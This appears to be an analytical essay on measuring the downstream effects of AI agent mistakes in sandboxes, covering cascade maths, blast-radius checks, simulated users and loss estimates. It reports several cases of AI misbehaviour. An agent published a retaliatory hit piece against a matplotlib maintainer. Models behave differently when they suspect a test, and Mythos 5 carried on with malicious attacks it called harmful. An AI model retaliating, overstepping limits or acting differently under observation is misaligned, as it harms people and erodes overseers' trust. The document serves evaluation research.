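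A count that stops at hop d includes only the first d + 1 terms, which add up to (1 − mᵈ⁺¹)/(1 − m). Dividing this by the total gives the share of events that the count includes:

share = 1 − mᵈ⁺¹

If m is 0.5, each call leads to two events in total, counting itself. A log of calls alone holds half of them, and following the chain for three further hops brings the share to about 94%. For other values of m, the picture can be much better or much worse:

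| m | Total events per call | Share in a log of calls alone | Share after one further hop | Share after three further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 19% |

When m is close to 1, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the expected number of events per call. A tester who estimates m at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect 10 events per call instead of 20.

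There is little evidence on how large m is in practice. Surbatovich and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a set of 30 IFTTT rules, slightly more than a typical user had, would on average contain at least two that form a chain. Most household rules at that time probably triggered no other rules. CascadeBench uses three to seven rules per cascade, a range its researchers chose rather than measured in companies. The 88 changes from one ServiceNow request are real, but this is a single example, and it counts changes to individual database fields.

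The formula stops working when m reaches 1. Every hop then adds as many events as the one before, so the sum grows without limit, as it does for the two systems that copy each other's changes. If m is above 1, each hop adds more events than the last. Real chains still end, because the software runs out of customers to email, a service limits the number of requests, or an engineer switches something off. The total then depends on whatever stops the spread, which can't be determined from m.

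The formula also gives wrong answers when the hops differ in kind, as in the shop. Each cancellation triggers three events, each of those triggers an average of one-third of an accounting entry, and the accounting entries trigger nothing. A tester who measured only the first hop would set m to 3 and get a total of −0.5 events per call.

Averaging over the whole graph doesn't fix this, even though it gives the right total. The 200 events trigger 160 others, so m is 0.8 and the formula correctly gives five events per call. But the tester had to know all 200 events to work out the 0.8, so the calculation adds nothing. With m at 0.8, the formula also implies that a count stopping at hop 1 includes 36% of the events, but it actually includes 80%.

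The better approach is to measure each hop separately and multiply. For the shop, this gives

1 + 3 + 3 × ⅓ = 5

events per call. If the same kind of event can occur at several hops, the tester can make a table M with the average number of events of each kind that every other kind directly triggers. The sum then becomes I + M + M² + …, where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the starting event. In the shop, M³ is zero because nothing follows an accounting entry, so the sum ends by itself even though each cancellation triggers three events.

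Averages can also hide rare but large cascades. Suppose one event in 20 triggers ten others and the rest trigger none. Each event still triggers 0.5 others on average, and the expected total per call is still two, but a test with 20 calls has a 36% chance of showing no downstream events. The tester could easily conclude that the calls are harmless.

### A three-hop limit in a backend system

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, had to choose a cut-off for GuardedAct, a system that checks an AI's proposed repairs to the backend of a website before carrying them out. A backend often consists of many small services that call one another, so restarting a faulty one can slow down or break others. GuardedAct simulates each repair and scores its "blast radius":

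B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum runs over all services s within three hops of the one that the repair a targets. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic, scaled from 0 to 1. The last term, p(s | a), is nominally the probability that the repair degrades the service. GuardedAct estimates it as the fraction of the simulated period that the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher.

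Suppose that a restart affects three services with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that they spend 12, 30 and 60 seconds of a simulated minute in a degraded state. The blast radius is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.53

The service that was down for the whole minute contributes the least because few requests go through it. Weighting services by traffic makes sense for keeping a website fast, but it would be a poor measure of an agent's effects in general, since a service that handles ten requests a day might send wire transfers.

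Cai and colleagues stopped at three hops because effects beyond that made up less than 2% of the total degradation in a pilot study. If the branching calculation applied, m⁴ would be below 0.02 and m below about 0.38. They give few details of the pilot, but the result is believable for the kind of system they tested.

The test backend ran as 30 units of software, far fewer than an agent could reach on the open internet, so after three hops there may have been few services left to affect. GuardedAct also relies on its map of the connections being complete, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge may not be the case where services change quickly. On the open internet, nobody has a complete map of which companies listen to which webhooks.

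Unlike a false record, a slowdown tends to fade as it spreads, because a service that waits an extra second for one reply may have other work it can finish on time. If a shop cancels an order by mistake, every system that copies the record will show the order as cancelled. The simulations also covered only 60 seconds by default, which is long enough to see a server slow down but not to see the effects of a job that runs at midnight.

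GuardedAct limited the damage in the researchers' own tests. Repairs that a language model wrote and executed directly degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 5.2% when GuardedAct was used. Restricting the model to five types of repair lowered the figure to 14.2% on its own, so the simulation doesn't account for all of the improvement. GuardedAct also passed 35% of the repairs to a human.

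Its rule for deciding which repairs need a human has an odd feature. It computes

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a)/B_max) · (1 − r(a))

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration and r(a) is a fixed score for how easy that type of repair is to undo. By default, a repair runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6. Undoing a configuration change has an r of 0.90, so its RC can never fall below 0.90. GuardedAct will therefore always let such a repair through, however far its effects spread in the simulation.

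### When reachability overstates the effects

Narayanan and Nagaraj define a failed agent's blast radius as every agent that the graph connects to it, directly or through others, with no weighting. In their simulated bank of 17 agents, the agent that executes trades fails a safety test and the system blocks six others, including one three hops away that formats reports.

Blocking all of them is reasonable for a cautious bank. But six is probably too high a count of what the failure changed, because the reports might have come out the same. An arrow in this kind of graph means that one event can affect another, not that it did. If a chain has three links and each works half the time, the last event happens only one time in eight, but a count of reachable events always includes it. Likewise, the ServiceNow workflow that lowers a user's clearance does nothing until the user has more than three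 items.

Older research on IFTTT gives some idea of how large the overstatement can be. Surbatovich and colleagues labeled each trigger and action by who could see or cause it, and flagged any rule that might leak private information or give outsiders control. They flagged around half of the 19,323 published rules they examined. The labels were deliberately broad. For example, they treated a cloud folder as shared with a group, even though many users keep theirs private.

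Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, checked this against 732 rules that 28 people had installed. An updated version of the automated analysis flagged about 57% of them. After looking at what each rule was for, the researchers judged that just over 3% of all the rules could cause harm by leaking information and that 8.6% posed a serious risk of outside control. Even if no rule had both problems, these rules would equal only about a fifth of the number flagged.

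This is good evidence that a list of possible effects can be several times longer than the list of likely ones, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for AI agents. The participants were hobbyists from home-automation forums. The study assessed rules one at a time, so it didn't measure how often whole chains run to the end. IFTTT also grew from 364 connected services in October 2016 to 1,228 in November 2019, which gave later users many more ways to build a chain.

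Cobb and colleagues also found risks that the automated analysis had missed. Many rules monitored family, friends or neighbors who might not have known they were being monitored. An analysis of who can see or control a device doesn't flag this, because the rule works as its owner intended. Counting everything reachable can therefore overstate the effects that spread through the links on the map and still omit effects that the map doesn't cover.

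Combining the two methods gives a better estimate. The tester can use the company's rules to list every event that could follow a call, then run the real automation many times to measure how often each occurs. The tester still has to subtract the baseline from the total. The five customers who would have cancelled on Thursday anyway would have set off the same emails, stock releases, refunds and accounting entries. These account for 25 of the 200 events by Friday, so the agent's mistake caused the other 175.

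## Effects that spread through people, reputation and money

In the hypothetical shop, software emails 40 customers that their orders are gone. A tester can look up the rules that determine the effects up to that point, but the later effects depend on whether customers open the email and what they do next, so the tester has to estimate how people behave.

### From a sent message to a lost sale

A message has to get through several steps before it changes what someone does. The mail system has to deliver it, and the recipient has to read it, believe it and act on it. The probability that a message leads to an action is therefore a product:

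P(action) = P(delivered) × P(read | delivered) × P(believed | read) × P(acted | believed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the people who got through the previous step. If a recipient passes the message on, the steps start again with the new reader.

Suppose that all 40 notices arrive, 60% of the customers read theirs within a day, every reader believes it, and a quarter of the readers buy the goods elsewhere. The expected number of lost sales is

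40 × 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.25 = 6

The shop loses six sales at 80 euros each, or 480 euros. This assumes the shop finds the mistake after a day and the other 34 customers accept a replacement order. If the shop took a month to find it, customers who never opened the notice would start to wonder where their parcel was, and more of them would go elsewhere.

Five of the 40 customers were going to cancel anyway. If those five are as likely as the rest to read the notice and switch, they account for 0.75 lost sales out of the six, and the agent's mistake accounts for the other 5.25. For simplicity, the calculations from here on assume that all 40 customers wanted their goods.

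Small errors in the rates compound because the rates multiply. If a tester has to guess all four rates and each guess is 20% too high, the result is about double the true value (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

The rates also differ between recipients, and the people most likely to read a message may also be the most likely to act on it. Suppose half of the customers are waiting eagerly for their goods. Of these, 90% read the notice and 40% of the readers buy elsewhere. The other half hardly care, so only 30% read it and 10% of the readers switch. The two groups still average 60% for reading and 25% for switching, but the number of lost sales is now

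20 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 7.8

The tester can avoid this error by measuring the switching rate among all the people who actually read the notice, which here is 32.5%.

The step that matters most depends on the message. The cancellation notice is true and comes from the shop, so customers have little reason to doubt it. Most of the protection against a forged invoice comes from clerks who don't believe it. A rude email from an agent can annoy the recipient and waste ten minutes of their time even if they believe none of it.

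The hardest step to estimate is probably how many people each recipient tells. Most customers will tell nobody or a couple of friends, but a journalist might tell a million people. The average number of new readers then depends almost entirely on a few recipients, and a small test will probably miss them.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Many sandboxes avoid these guesses by having a language model play the person. Two studies from 2026 checked how well this works on τ-bench, a benchmark where a customer asks a company's agent for help, such as with returning an item.

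Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A tester who relied on the simulations with the highest success rate would have seen a failure rate of 22.2%, and would have had to multiply it by about 1.6 to get the 36.4% found with real people.

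The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give the agent their email address and order number straight away, while a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. People used more accusatory language, whereas simulators often just tried another approach.

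Not every simulator made the agent look better. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behavior than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The choice of simulator alone changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

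Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose that an agent succeeds with real people on 30% of hard tasks and 60% of moderate ones, and that the simulator gives 20% and 70%. With equal numbers of each, the average is 45% both times, and the simulator looks perfect. To catch this, both studies checked calibration. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

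ECE = Σ (share of tasks in group b) × |simulated success in b − real success in b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. In the example, with two groups, it is 0.10.

By this measure, some simulators did quite well. Batches of real people had an ECE of 0.081 when compared with one another, and GPT-4o's was only slightly higher at 0.096, even though it wrote so differently from a real customer. GPT-5.1 reacted to setbacks more like real people, but its ECE was 0.172. A tester who only needs the right number of failures might therefore prefer GPT-4o, even though it is less lifelike.

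Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person didn't work well either. In their test on 50 tasks, some features of its writing became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Language models are also poor at judging how annoyed a customer would be. The participants rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher than the participants did, by 18% of the rating scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed. A tester who relies on such ratings will probably underestimate the damage to customer relations.

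Checking the database is a poor substitute for asking the customer. In τ-bench, a run passes if the final database matches the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. This also weakens the 1.6 figure above, because many of the failures included in it didn't seem like failures to the customer.

All of these participants were playing customers who wanted the agent's help. Someone who receives an unwanted email from an agent has much less reason to cooperate, and neither study covered such people. A simulator could well overstate how many of them respond, because its prompt always includes the message, while a person may never read it. If it is as polite as the simulated customers, it would also understate how many complain, demand money or tell a reporter.

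A reasonable compromise is to take delivery and reading rates from real mail records and use volunteers for the later steps. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Even then, volunteers may be calmer than real customers because they haven't lost an order.

### An agent's post about a matplotlib maintainer

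Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that gets about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, describes what happened after he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The rejection was routine because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any contribution.

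The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act on the internet with little supervision. It researched Shambaugh's past work and wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". It published the post on its own website. It also replied to the closed request with a link to the post, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

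According to the timeline in The Shamblog's *Forensics and More Fallout*, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. It later apologized and promised to keep its replies "focused on the work, not the people", as quoted in Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

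The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days. *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), Shambaugh's fourth post, quotes the operator's statement, as copied in the AI Incident Database. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described giving the agent very short instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The statement also includes "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not". The agent's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!"

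Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote or manually prompted the post while pretending to be an agent. Gizmodo was more doubtful, partly because the agent's blog contained a fill-in-the-blanks template, which suggested that someone had told it to blog. The operator admits giving that instruction, so the template is weak evidence either way.

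Who chose the words hardly matters for measuring the post's effects, because readers saw the same post either way. It matters much more for prediction, because if the operator ordered the attack, the case is poor evidence of how often an unsupervised agent would do the same.

### What people did next

The agent submitted a code request and wrote some comments and a few blog posts. People did the rest, sometimes with AI tools.

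Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting his own account because he wanted to establish his side of the story quickly. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. Within two hours of the story taking off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists who had nothing to do with the agent created it.

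On February 13, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had generated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and made up plausible quotes. Ars Technica retracted the article and, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reported, fired its senior AI reporter.

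Accounts differ on how long the false quotes stayed up. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* gives two days, but a reader's comment under Shambaugh's second post reproduces a Friday afternoon message from an Ars Technica staff member announcing that the site had pulled the story. The article had appeared that same afternoon, so it may have been up for only a few hours, and far fewer people may have seen the quotes than two days of traffic would suggest.

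Most of the events in this story probably wouldn't have happened without the agent's post:

| Event | Who acted | Without the agent's post? |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib turned down the code | Maintainers | Would have happened anyway |
| Shambaugh spent hours on a reply | Shambaugh | Would not have happened |
| Some commenters sided with the agent | Readers | Would not have happened |
| Someone created a RATHBUN coin | Unknown | Very unlikely |
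| Ars Technica published these false quotes | A reporter with an AI tool | Would not have happened |
| Ars Technica fired the reporter | The publisher | Unlikely at that time |

The agent's lost contribution doesn't count as an effect of the post, because Shambaugh had already rejected it when the agent wrote the post. The maintainers also concluded later that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth the trouble. The firing is harder to attribute, because if the reporter had kept using AI tools in the same way, another story might have led to the same result. In that case, the agent's post mostly affected the timing.

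Shambaugh's "quarter" is based on only some of the comments, and most readers never comment, so it shouldn't be used as the probability that a reader believes an agent's attack. He also noticed that people seemed more likely to side with the agent after reading only its version. If so, the share of readers who believe the attack depends heavily on whether the target can publish a reply and get people to read it.

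Shambaugh was unusually well placed to do this. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had time to write. Someone with none of these advantages might have suffered far more from the same post.

Software can also read these posts. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh described a scenario in which an employer's AI screening tool finds the post and marks him as a "prejudiced hypocrite". He has not reported in any of his posts that this has happened. When he asked chatbots to look into the story, they often broke off the conversation, which he attributed to their safety filters. Commenters on his blog said instead that people had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. Readers' reactions may therefore have changed what later readers could see.

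To reproduce what really happened, a sandbox would have needed a forum, a newsroom and someone willing to launch a coin.

### Putting a price on the effects

Money at least has a unit. A company's losses from an agent's mistake usually include the money it loses directly, the cost of repairing the damage, the business it loses, and whatever it owes to others. For the 40 cancelled orders, with invented figures, the shop's bill might look like this:

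| Kind of loss | What it covers | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | Payment fees on 40 refunds | 60 |
| Repair | Four hours of staff time | 120 |
| Lost business | Profit on six lost sales | 180 |
| Liability | Compensation for one customer who paid more elsewhere | 30 |
| Total | | 390 |

The lost business comes to 180 euros rather than 480 because the shop still has the goods. If it paid 50 euros for each item and can sell them to others at no extra cost, it loses 30 euros of profit on each lost sale.

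The accounts show 40 refunds of 80 euros, or 3,200 euros. But 34 of those customers accepted a replacement order and paid again, so the shop got 2,720 euros back. The remaining 480 euros are the six lost sales. A less careful tester could easily arrive at ten times the total by adding all the refunds to the 480 euros of lost sales and the 210 euros for the other three items, which gives 3,890 euros. That figure counts the lost sales twice and includes the 2,720 euros the shop recovered.

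The total also depends on whose losses count. The competitor gained six sales, so the loss to the whole market is smaller than the loss to the shop. If the shop's insurer pays the 30 euros in compensation, the insurer bears that loss instead of the shop. Adding up the losses that the shop, the customer and the insurer each report could count the same 30 euros three times. A tester should decide whose losses to count before adding them up.

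Chen's insurance proposal mostly avoids this by fixing the insured company, the time window, the type of action and the currency in the contract. But adding up the charges would still overstate the damage in some cases, because Chen sets negative charges to zero, so an action that lowers the expected loss earns no credit. If a wrong cancellation raises the expected loss by 10 euros and a quick correction lowers it by 8, the charges total 10 euros, but the net increase is 2. The rule is sensible for an insurer who doesn't want to pay agents for fixing their own mistakes, but estimating the real damage requires the net figure.

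Counting incidents can lead to double counting too. The AI Incident Database covers the attack on Shambaugh in Incident 1373 and the false quotes in Ars Technica in Incident 1392. Separate entries are reasonable for a catalogue, since different people made different mistakes, but a tester measuring the damage from the agent's post should treat them as one chain. The number of reports is also a poor measure of damage. Four of the six reports on Incident 1373 are Shambaugh's own posts, and the entry lists the parties allegedly harmed but no amounts.

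### Why reputation is harder to measure

Reputation has no agreed unit. In Shambaugh's case, the available measures are a share of hostile comments, some hours of lost time and a lot of news coverage, and there is no obvious way to add these together. It is also unclear whether the net effect on his reputation was good or bad. In the same week, he wrote that the attack had "been effective" and that his reply had "thankfully worked, for now". Both can be true if the agent persuaded a minority and he persuaded most of the rest. He also became much better known, and the magazine *Actuarial Review* later interviewed him for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

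A tester can measure a shop's reputation by what customers do afterwards. Suppose 22% of customers with cancelled orders buy again within a year, compared with 27% of similar customers whose orders went through. The difference of 5 percentage points estimates the damage, and the tester can convert it into lost profit.

Five percent of 40 customers is two people, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. By a standard rule of thumb, the shop would need about 1,200 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5% difference. A single mistake rarely affects that many people, so the shop may suffer damage that no comparison can detect.

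The result also takes a year to arrive, and in that time a competitor might cut its prices or the shop might raise its own. The comparison group helps because price changes affect both groups. It stops helping if the mistake makes the news, since customers whose orders went through may then leave as well. Both groups would shrink, the difference between them would stay small, and the tester would conclude that the mistake did little harm. It is then better to compare the shop with similar shops.

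A tester can also double count damage to reputation. Suppose the shop's owners want to sell it, and a buyer offers 5,000 euros less because of the bad publicity. If the buyer based that reduction on the sales the shop will probably lose, the 5,000 euros already includes those losses, so the tester should count only one of the two.

### Rare losses that dominate the average

Most mistakes like the shop's cost a few hundred euros and go no further. Suppose that one in 1,000 turns into a public scandal that costs the company 2 million euros. The average loss per mistake is then

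390 + 2,000,000/1,000 = 2,390 euros

The scandals account for 84% of this, even though 999 mistakes out of 1,000 don't lead to one.

A test with 100 repetitions has a 90% chance of containing no scandal, in which case the measured average would be 390 euros. With one scandal, the average would be 20,390 euros. No possible result is close to the true figure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one scandal would require about 3,000 repetitions, assuming the sandbox can produce scandals at all.

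We can't get the missing rate from real cases either. Shambaugh's story became famous because it spread, and he notes there was little reason beforehand to expect it would. To estimate how likely that was, we'd need to know how many other people have received a hostile post from an agent and ignored it, but news coverage will rarely include them.

Insurers have long had to deal with this kind of risk, and they usually charge more than the average loss to cover it. For the risk measure in his proposal, Chen's standard choice is the entropic measure, which for a single step is

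ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ sets how cautious the insurer is. The exponential gives very large losses much more weight than a plain average does. With γ at 1/500,000 per euro, the shop's risk is about 26,500 euros per mistake instead of 2,390. With γ at 1/200,000 per euro, it is about 628,000 euros.

So the choice of γ can matter more than anything the tester measured, and Chen has no loss data to base it on. The formula can also fail. If the probability of a loss above x falls only as a power of x, the formula gives infinity for every value of γ, even when the plain average loss is finite, as it is for 1/x². An insurer can avoid this by capping its payouts, but the cap doesn't reduce the harm.

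Reporting the typical loss and the rare one separately is usually more informative. In this example, a tester could report that a mistake typically costs the shop about 390 euros, that a scandal would cost about 2 million, and that the true rate of scandals might be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The average loss would then be between 590 and 20,390 euros.

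## What it means for a sandbox to undercount

By Friday, the agent's mistake at the invented shop accounts for 175 events, while the sandbox log reports 40. The undercount factor compares the two:

U = real effects / reported effects

Here U is 175/40, or about 4.4. The sandbox undercounts if the factor is above 1 and overcounts if it is below 1.

The same log can undercount damage in one unit and overcount it in another. If a tester values each cancelled order at its price of 80 euros, the log implies 3,200 euros of damage. The actual cost to the shop was 390 euros, so U measured in money is about 0.12. Anyone who quotes U should therefore state the unit, the baseline and the end date, and use the same ones for both counts.

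The factor also can't be calculated when the sandbox count is zero. A mock shop has no customers, so a test in it records no lost sales, and six real lost sales can't be divided by zero. Publishing both counts along with the factor is safer.

### A ratio and a difference

Researchers often measure the distance between a test and reality as a difference instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take their definition from robotics, where engineers have long trained robots in simulators. The sim-to-real gap of an agent π is

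G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the agent's score on some metric in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same metric in reality.

In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the failure rates of 22.2% and 36.4% give a gap of 14.2 percentage points and a U of about 1.6. If a better agent failed in 1% of simulated conversations and 2% of real ones, the gap would shrink to one point, but U would rise to 2. A company with a million conversations a year would then expect 10,000 failures and get 20,000.

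The two measures can also disagree because they compare different things. If the metric is the number of cancelled orders, a good replica of the shop gives 40 and so does the real shop, so the sim-to-real gap is zero. U is still 4.4, because it compares what the sandbox reported with everything the mistake caused. A tester could choose "all effects" as the metric, but the sandbox cannot compute it.

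### Four places where simulation and reality differ

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent observes something about the world and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward.

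What an agent observes in a sandbox differs from what it observes in real use because real users make typos, leave things out and write in many languages. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but copied a Chinese word into a field where the service expected English. A service will usually reject such a call, so a shop that tests its agent only in English might overestimate how many orders the agent cancels for Chinese-speaking customers and underestimate how many unwanted parcels they receive.

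Agents act differently in a sandbox than in real use because real tools overlap. A shop might have one function that cancels an order and another that cancels a subscription, while a test offers only the one the task needs. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoy tools with the same name and an empty description.

Transitions, the changes from one state to the next, differ between a sandbox and the real world because real services time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data. An agent that gets no reply may repeat its call, as a webhook's sender does, and refund a customer twice.

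Rewards differ because a test may score only whether the agent completed the task, while its operator also pays for delays and fees.

It isn't clear which of these mismatches matters most. Liu and colleagues call the mismatch in transitions "often most severe", but they cite experiments where changes to the reward hurt agents most. Their paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, and its only detailed figures concern observations.

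The account also leaves out much of what we need to study downstream effects. For an agent that calls tools, Liu and colleagues treat the transition as the environment's response to the call. If a customer reads a cancellation notice on Wednesday and buys elsewhere, nothing goes back to the agent, so a sandbox can get all four parts right from the agent's point of view without simulating that customer.

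### Five sources of error

A tester who counts side effects has to simulate the agent's surroundings, record what happens and judge the result. Errors can enter at each stage, and most of them can push the count either way:

| Source of error | Count too low | Count too high |
|---|---|---|
| The record stops too early | Effects continue after the log ends | Someone later reverses the effect, or it would have happened anyway |
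| The emulated tool behaves wrongly | It never times out, so the agent never repeats a refund | It accepts a cancellation that Shopify would refuse |
| The agent believes it is in a test | It behaves better because someone may be grading it | It takes more risks because nobody real can get hurt |
| The test omits situations that occur in use | The missing situations cause failures | The missing situations are the easy ones |
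| The judge makes mistakes | It misses failures | It flags harmless actions |

Ending the record early nearly always lowers the count, but the other errors can raise it by more, so sandboxes don't necessarily undercount overall.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 difficult tasks and wants to know what 1,000 ordinary tasks would do in the real shop. Each wrong cancellation leads to five events, of which the log holds one. Shopify would refuse a fifth of the cancellations that the emulator accepted. The agent makes 1.5 times as many mistakes when it doesn't suspect a test. Only a tenth of real tasks are as difficult as the ones in the test, and the rest cause no mistakes. Finally, a tenth of the mistakes that the judge flagged were harmless. The factor is then

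U = 5 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

The sandbox logs only a fifth of the events that follow each mistake but still counts nearly twice as many effects as the real tasks would cause. If the test tasks had been typical of real ones, U would have been 5.4.

The multiplication assumes that the errors don't affect one another. This is doubtful, because a difficult or dangerous task is also more likely to make the agent suspect a test.

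### When an agent suspects a test

Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted or whether it changes what they do.

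Much of the evidence on behaviour suggests that sandboxes undercount. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude in simulated scenarios that included blackmail and corporate espionage, and found that it misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, so newer models may behave differently.

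*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, gives a more recent figure. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Even if suspicion explains the whole difference, it may have little effect on the overall rate. For example, if a fifth of the episodes showed suspicion, the overall rate would be 36% instead of 39%, and U would be only about 1.08. Suspicion also didn't always make the model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but it decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

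These comparisons don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, since the episodes may have differed in other ways. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes an experiment that comes closer to showing this. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

Other evidence points towards an overcount. An agent that thinks it is being graded has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks the people around it are simulated may see no reason to hold back. Anthropic built a simulated copy of a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the copy, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because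 they had correctly identified the simulation, the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

However, a model's statements about its situation don't always determine what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They summarised a transcript in which Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. To this summary they added as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it about the situation.

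After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it carried on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would do real harm.

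Anthropic got a similar result when it edited a different Mythos 5 transcript, although this time the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.

A model that attacks regardless of what it learns about the target is alarming, but its behaviour in the sandbox is a fair guide to what it would do outside, because what it believes hardly changes its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5's results are harder to interpret. It made no attacks in this experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left out GPT-6 Astra's results because it recognized the simulation too often.

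Testers can't remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested just by telling it the situation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still classified the situation as a test 15 to 55% of the time. If both groups in an experiment partly suspect a test, the results will probably understate the difference between them. The paper also attributes some bad behaviour in tests to models doing what they think researchers want, and a test that provokes this will overcount.

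More realistic tests work better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests with simulations of ordinary use. On three measures of awareness, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and generally much closer to them than the rates in handcrafted tests. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some high-stakes tasks may give away even a realistic test, because nobody yet assigns such work to models.

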